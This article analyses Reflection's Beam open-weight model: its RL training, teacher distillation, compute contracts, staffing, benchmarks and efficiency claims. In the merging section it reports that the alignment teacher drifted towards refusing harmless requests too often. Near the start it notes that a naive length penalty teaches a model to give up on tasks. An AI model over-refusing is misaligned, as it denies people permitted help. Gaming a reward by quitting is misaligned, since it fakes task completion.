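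Antonoglou told Marshall that a model trained with a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task". His solution was to do a very large amount of RL, which he said teaches the model to be both correct and brief. He said "You don't give up anything" when asked what Beam had sacrificed for shorter answers.

If a model is rewarded for quitting, more training alone will only make it better at quitting. It also needs enough successes for correctness to matter more than length. Reflection's choice of tasks probably mattered as much as the amount of training, because a correct answer usually scores higher than a short wrong one when a group of attempts includes both successes and failures.

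The results fit Antonoglou's account. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the trained model scored higher than the version before RL at similar output lengths. Response lengths also stayed fairly stable while the mix of tasks stayed the same, whereas a model learning to give up would have written shorter and shorter responses. But Reflection has published no run without the length penalty, so it hasn't shown whether the penalty lowered performance.

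### "No sign of a plateau"

Reflection says that more RL kept improving Beam's abilities, "with no sign of a plateau". Its evidence is benchmark scores measured at intervals during the run, on tasks it had excluded from training. The model solved 35 percent of DeepSWE tasks at the first attempt when the run was 79 percent complete, and 41 percent by the end.

Some of what the model learned carried over to other kinds of work. It trained on no search or browsing tasks until the run was 83 percent complete, yet its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27 and 83 percent marks. Reflection also spent long periods training the model on only mathematics, science and competitive programming, or only software engineering, and scores in the omitted areas held up.

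These curves show the model was still improving when the run ended, but not how much another month would have added. Reflection changed the mix of tasks five times and introduced harder software tasks at the 83 percent mark, between the two DeepSWE measurements. The late gain may therefore have come as much from better tasks as from more computation. Separating the two effects would require several runs of different lengths on the same tasks, much like the scaling ladder Reflection used for pretraining.

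There are also reasons to expect diminishing returns from the same tasks. At the start, the model reliably solved about 10 percent of the competitive programming problems, and by the end about 70 percent, which left far fewer to learn from. Reflection's own analysis of the alignment teacher points the same way. It models the growth of the average reward R as

dR/dt = κη · σ_R

where σ_R is the spread of scores within a group and κη is a constant fitted to one run. As attempts at the same task become equally good, the spread shrinks and learning slows. Across 318 training runs, the gains this equation predicted had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones. To keep improving, Reflection would need a steady supply of harder tasks as well as more chips.

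### Merging the two teachers

The alignment teacher started from the same midtrained model but learned from conversations, instructions and safety tests. Judges and reward models supplied many of its scores, because no program can test whether an answer is helpful.

To combine the two, Reflection trained a third copy, the student, with on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer, and a teacher then works out how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token at every point in that answer. Training reduces the difference

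D = Σ p_student(v) · log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

summed over every token v in the vocabulary and averaged over the positions in the answer. No other reward is involved. Because the student learns from its own answers, it gets guidance in the situations that it actually reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.

The agentic teacher supervised all the coding, mathematics and search tasks, and the alignment teacher supervised all the safety tasks and ordinary conversation. For instruction-following and long-document tasks, the platform selected one of the two teachers at random with equal probability. It reused the asynchronous system from the main RL run.

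The teacher's chips sent the model's internal representation, 5,120 numbers per position, and the training chips reconstructed the token probabilities from it. Sending a probability for each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary would have required moving far more data.

| Benchmark | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
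| SWE-Bench Pro v1 (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

The merged model kept most of both teachers' abilities and sometimes outperformed them, although it lost about three points on DeepSWE. The trade-off was greater in safety, where merging reduced refusals of harmful requests by 4.4 percent in relative terms but increased compliance with harmless ones by 9.9 percent, partly reversing the alignment teacher's drift towards refusing too much.

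### What Reflection released

According to Deutscher, the October 2026 release included Beam's weights at several levels of precision and a small drafter model to speed up text generation. It also included recipes for fine-tuning Beam, tools for measuring how developers' changes affect its abilities and safety, and ready-made configurations for running it. Reflection said it would add recipes for self-distillation and contribute some of what it had learned to open-source projects.

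That list does not include the RL platform's code or the million training tasks. Outsiders can measure how well Beam performs and how many tokens it uses, but they can't rerun its training or confirm the number of rollouts, the age of the tokens or the 12-second updates. For those they depend on Reflection's own account, which is more believable because it is detailed and includes failures and figures that undercut the company's headline claims.

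Other developers have made this part of their work public. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* introduces Prime Intellect's RL framework, prime-rl, and PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) describes another open framework for large-scale RL on MoE models. Miles generates attempts with SGLang, trains with Megatron-LM and coordinates the work with Ray, and Reflection's platform draws on the same three components. Outside engineers can therefore test much of the general design on public code, but not Reflection's additions or how well they worked on 10,500 chips.

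## Whether the compute, staff and results were at frontier scale

Reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips is a very large job for a startup. Whether it was "frontier scale" depends on what other laboratories were doing at the time, and on whether the phrase refers to the resources behind a model or to its quality. The resources are easier to check, and most of them arrived after October 2025.

### What "secured a cluster" came to

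The first computing contract to become public after the announcement was with GMI Cloud, which rents out AI chips. In November 2025, GMI announced that Reflection would train its next models on GMI's clusters in the United States. It did not disclose the price, the type of chips or the number of chips. This may have been the cluster Laskin had in mind, or an addition to it.

Much bigger contracts followed in the summer of 2026. In June, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*, Reflection agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for GB300 chips and other hardware at the Colossus 2 data centre. The payments would total $6.3 billion over 42 months, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection's firm commitment was closer to six months' rent, or $900 million. In July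 it signed a second contract, worth more than $1 billion, with the cloud provider Nebius. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) reports that this contract also covers GB300s and runs through 2029.

Reflection almost certainly did not train Beam on the cluster it had secured in October 2025, because Beam's GB300s came from a deal that was only a few months old at the launch.

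The older cluster could plausibly have handled the pretraining run, but the RL run would have been harder. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions a "Blackwell migration". Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300, so the earlier machines were probably from the previous generation, Hopper. Hopper chips can handle a pretraining run of this size. DeepSeek did about the same amount of arithmetic for its V3 model on 2,048 of them in under two months. The RL run may have taken as many as 7.1 million GB300 chip-hours, which would keep 2,048 chips busy for nearly five months even if each were as fast as a GB300.

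Reflection also mentions an earlier, 100-billion-parameter version of its alignment teacher. It gives no date for that model, but it more plausibly used the 2025 cluster to train a model of that size than to train Beam.

Nvidia makes the chips covered by these contracts, has invested $800 million in Reflection, according to Axios, and has invested in Nebius more than once. The chips are still real, but Reflection's access to them is not an independent judgment of its platform, because Nvidia gains when a company it has funded rents Nvidia hardware.

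### From 60 people to about 230

FutureSearch reports that Reflection had around 230 employees by July 2026, almost four times as many as in October 2025. The contributor list in Beam's technical report takes up about two pages. Sixty people may have built the first version of the platform, but a much larger company used it to train Beam.

Some of the growth in staff was probably unavoidable. Reflection kept engineers on call throughout its multi-week runs, with formal handovers between shifts and a shared logbook of failures. A company of 60 that is also collecting data and designing the model would find it hard to staff that rota. Reflection also relied on outsiders, including data vendors, the operators of rented data centres and the developers of the public software it built on.

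Reflection's staff of 230 is small next to the thousands who work at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the company had plenty of money. The SpaceXAI rent alone comes to about $650,000 per employee per month. A good training platform lets a small team use that much hardware, so the high ratio of rent to staff is some evidence in Reflection's favour. It also reflects Reflection's funding, since few small teams could have afforded that rent.

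### Other laboratories' training runs

In October 2025 Reflection described its platform as something "once thought possible only inside the world's top labs". The table compares Beam with four other open-weight models, with pretraining compute estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. The figures for the other models come from their developers.

| Model and release | Total / active parameters (billions) | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Chips | Pretraining operations (× 10²⁴) |
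|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 405 / 405 | 15.6 | up to 16,384 H100 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 671 / 37 | 14.8 | 2,048 H800 | 3.3 |
| INTELLECT-3, November 2025 | 106 / 12 | used Z.ai's base model | 512 H200, for later training only | – |
| Trinity Large, January 2026 | about 400 / 13 | 17 | 2,048 B300 | 1.3 |
| Beam, October 2026 | 501 / 23.4 | 23.8 | 6,144 GB300 | 3.3 |

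Beam's pretraining took almost exactly as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3's, which DeepSeek had finished ten months before Reflection made its claim. Meta had used more than eleven times as much on Llama 3.1, a dense model, in 2024. Even if every RL chip-hour had done as much useful arithmetic as a pretraining chip-hour, Beam's total with the RL run included would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of Llama's. The true figure is probably lower, because generating text during RL tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

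Reflection also used its chips less efficiently than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek needed about 2.7 million chip-hours to pretrain V3 and Reflection about 3.2 million to pretrain Beam, although Reflection's newer GB300s have more than twice the peak BF16 speed of DeepSeek's H800s. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, which explains some of the difference, and its total may leave out time lost to failures.

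Beam isn't at the frontier in parameter count either. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the models Reflection compares it with, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Pretraining K3 would take 4.4 times as much arithmetic as pretraining Beam on the same number of tokens.

The term "frontier scale" best fits Reflection's reinforcement learning (RL). Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 chips for about two months, or roughly 0.7 million chip-hours, including both supervised training and RL. Reflection's RL run was perhaps ten times as large and used faster chips. Reflection believes the run was one of the largest by any open lab, which is plausible but hard to check because few developers publish the size of their RL runs.

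The startup Arcee had also done much of this already, having pretrained Trinity Large from scratch nine months before Beam came out. This somewhat weakens Reflection's "once thought possible" claim. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is cheaper than pretraining, but it published its RL code, which Reflection has not done. DeepSeek has released parts of its infrastructure, such as DeepEP, but not its RL training code.

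Large companies were still building the same skills in 2026. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its own base model for the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 without any text generated by language models, then applied RL. What Reflection did was therefore still uncommon, but by 2026 it was no longer limited to a few top labs.

### Scores against other open models

Resources matter to most users only if they produce a good model. In Reflection's own tables, Beam scores close to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and clearly behind the newest Chinese models in coding.

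| Benchmark (percent) | Beam | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 43.3 | 44.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work) | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| AutomationBench, public (business workflows) | 39.3 | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 36.0 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 39.1 |
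| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.6 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 90.9 |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* that the rivals' scores at the October preview came from outside testers, so the conditions may have differed from those for Beam. Reflection has also published three DeepSWE scores for Beam: 44.4 in October, 43.3 in the main comparison of its technical report, and 40.2 in the chapter on merging the two teachers. Differences of this kind are far too small to explain the gap of about 31 points between Beam and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

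Reflection's comparison on SWE Atlas, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a codebase, is best ignored. Reflection lists 61.0 for GLM-5.3 and 68.0 for Kimi K3, which are exactly their DeepSWE scores, so this looks like a copying error. Beam's score of 31.8 is modest, given that Reflection's first product answered questions about codebases.

Reflection says that Beam "advances the Western open-weight frontier". Beam beats the two Western models in the tables, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, on most of the coding and tool tests, including Terminal-Bench, where Inkling scored 63.8 and Nemotron 56.4. But Reflection left out Muse Spark Open, which Meta released one day before Beam's weights. Marshall reports that Meta calls it the most capable US open-weight model so far.

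The base model is better evidence for the platform. Reflection compared it, before RL, with the base versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Beam solved 63.7 percent of the problems in the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, while none of the others solved more than 12 percent. Its general knowledge was unremarkable, with a score of 72.6 percent on MMLU-Pro against Nemotron's 79.1. Much of the mathematics result probably came from midtraining, which included many exercises with worked solutions. Even so, Reflection had evidently made a strong starting point for RL, which was Antonoglou's stated reason for building base models.

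### What the independent rankings show

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. Shortly after its release in October 2026, Beam scored 30 on the index, according to FutureSearch. That put it tenth among open-weight models, 16 points behind the leader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, with harder tests and more private questions. FutureSearch reports that Beam now scores about 17.7. The score is lower because the scale changed, so only comparisons within the same version are meaningful. Beam is well below the leading models on version 5. When that version came out, the best models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, and the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

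The new version may suit Beam less well than the old one. For instance, Artificial Analysis dropped its long-document test, AA-LCR, on which Beam had roughly matched the two GLM models. But it added a coding benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainer would merge the model's changes, and Reflection built Beam for coding.

Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46.5, and Thinking Machines, another young US company, has released Inkling 2 Small, which scores about 30.6. Any lead Beam had among Western open models in October was gone within weeks.

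FutureSearch gives Reflection an 8 percent chance of having the top open-weight model at any point before 2028, down from 11 percent in an earlier estimate. This forecast depends as much on Reflection's next models as on Beam. The company now rents far more computing capacity than it had in 2025.

### Three to four times less compute

Reflection's claim for Beam concerns efficiency rather than raw ability. In October it said that Beam performed about as well as GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests while using three to four times less inference compute, the computation needed to run a finished model. In the technical report, Reflection kept the figure but changed the comparison from GLM-5.2 to "many models of its class".

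Pogorelec describes the formula behind the estimate:

C = 2 · N · T

Here N is the number of active parameters and T is the average number of tokens the model generates. The factor of two stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters to Beam's 23.4 billion, so each of its tokens takes about 1.7 times as much compute. For the total to be three to four times as high, GLM-5.2 must also generate about 1.8 to 2.3 times as many tokens. The claimed advantage therefore depends partly on Beam's smaller active network and partly on its shorter answers, which Reflection's length penalty was meant to produce.

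The formula leaves out the compute needed to process the prompt, the compute used by attention, and the overhead of serving the model, and Reflection calls the result approximate. Leaving out the prompt is a serious omission for a coding agent, which typically reads much more, in files and command output, than it writes.

The choice of rivals matters even more because, according to Marshall, Reflection's chart of scores against tokens includes GLM-5.2, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and an older Meta model, but no DeepSeek model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash uses only 16 billion active parameters to generate output and 8 billion to process input. By Reflection's own formula, Beam would have to generate about a third fewer tokens to match it, and Beam's coding scores would still be lower.

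Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favourably with V4.1 Flash. He cited an early comment from Artificial Analysis that Beam looked set to be among the most token-efficient open models "for its level of intelligence". That supports the claim about short answers, but it is not a comparison with DeepSeek. A weaker model can also be efficient for its level of intelligence and still be a poor choice for a hard task.

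Artificial Analysis' later *Comparison of Models* provides some support for Beam's speed. Beam has the third-lowest time per task, behind two OpenAI models running at low effort. Artificial Analysis divides the number of output tokens by the model's output speed, so both short answers and a good hosting service reduce the time. A quick failure counts the same as a quick success. Beam is fast and its answers are short, but the claim that it uses three to four times less compute holds only against some of its competitors.

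### Later than planned, earlier than forecast

Reflection originally aimed to release its model in early 2026, according to FutureSearch. From February, the company said the release would come "later this year". The October release came roughly half a year after the first target.

By August, FutureSearch expected a longer wait. It gave a 10 percent chance of a release by 15 October and a 90 percent chance by late October 2027, with a median date in late January 2027. Reflection released the weights on 16 October, at the early edge of that range. It was unclear in August which model would count as the flagship, because The Information, a technology news site, had reported plans for a first model in 2026 and a larger one in early 2027. FutureSearch counted Beam as the flagship.

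FutureSearch had been sceptical largely because Reflection gained access to the Colossus 2 chips only in June. It did not believe any laboratory could fit frontier-scale pretraining and all the later training into three months. Beam's main runs took less than eight weeks in total, not counting the alignment teacher, the merging and the tests before release.

Beam's modest size shortened pretraining, but the short schedule still counts in the platform's favour. Training was quick once the machines were in place, which suggests that Reflection missed its early-2026 target mainly because it was waiting for chips and preparing its data and software.
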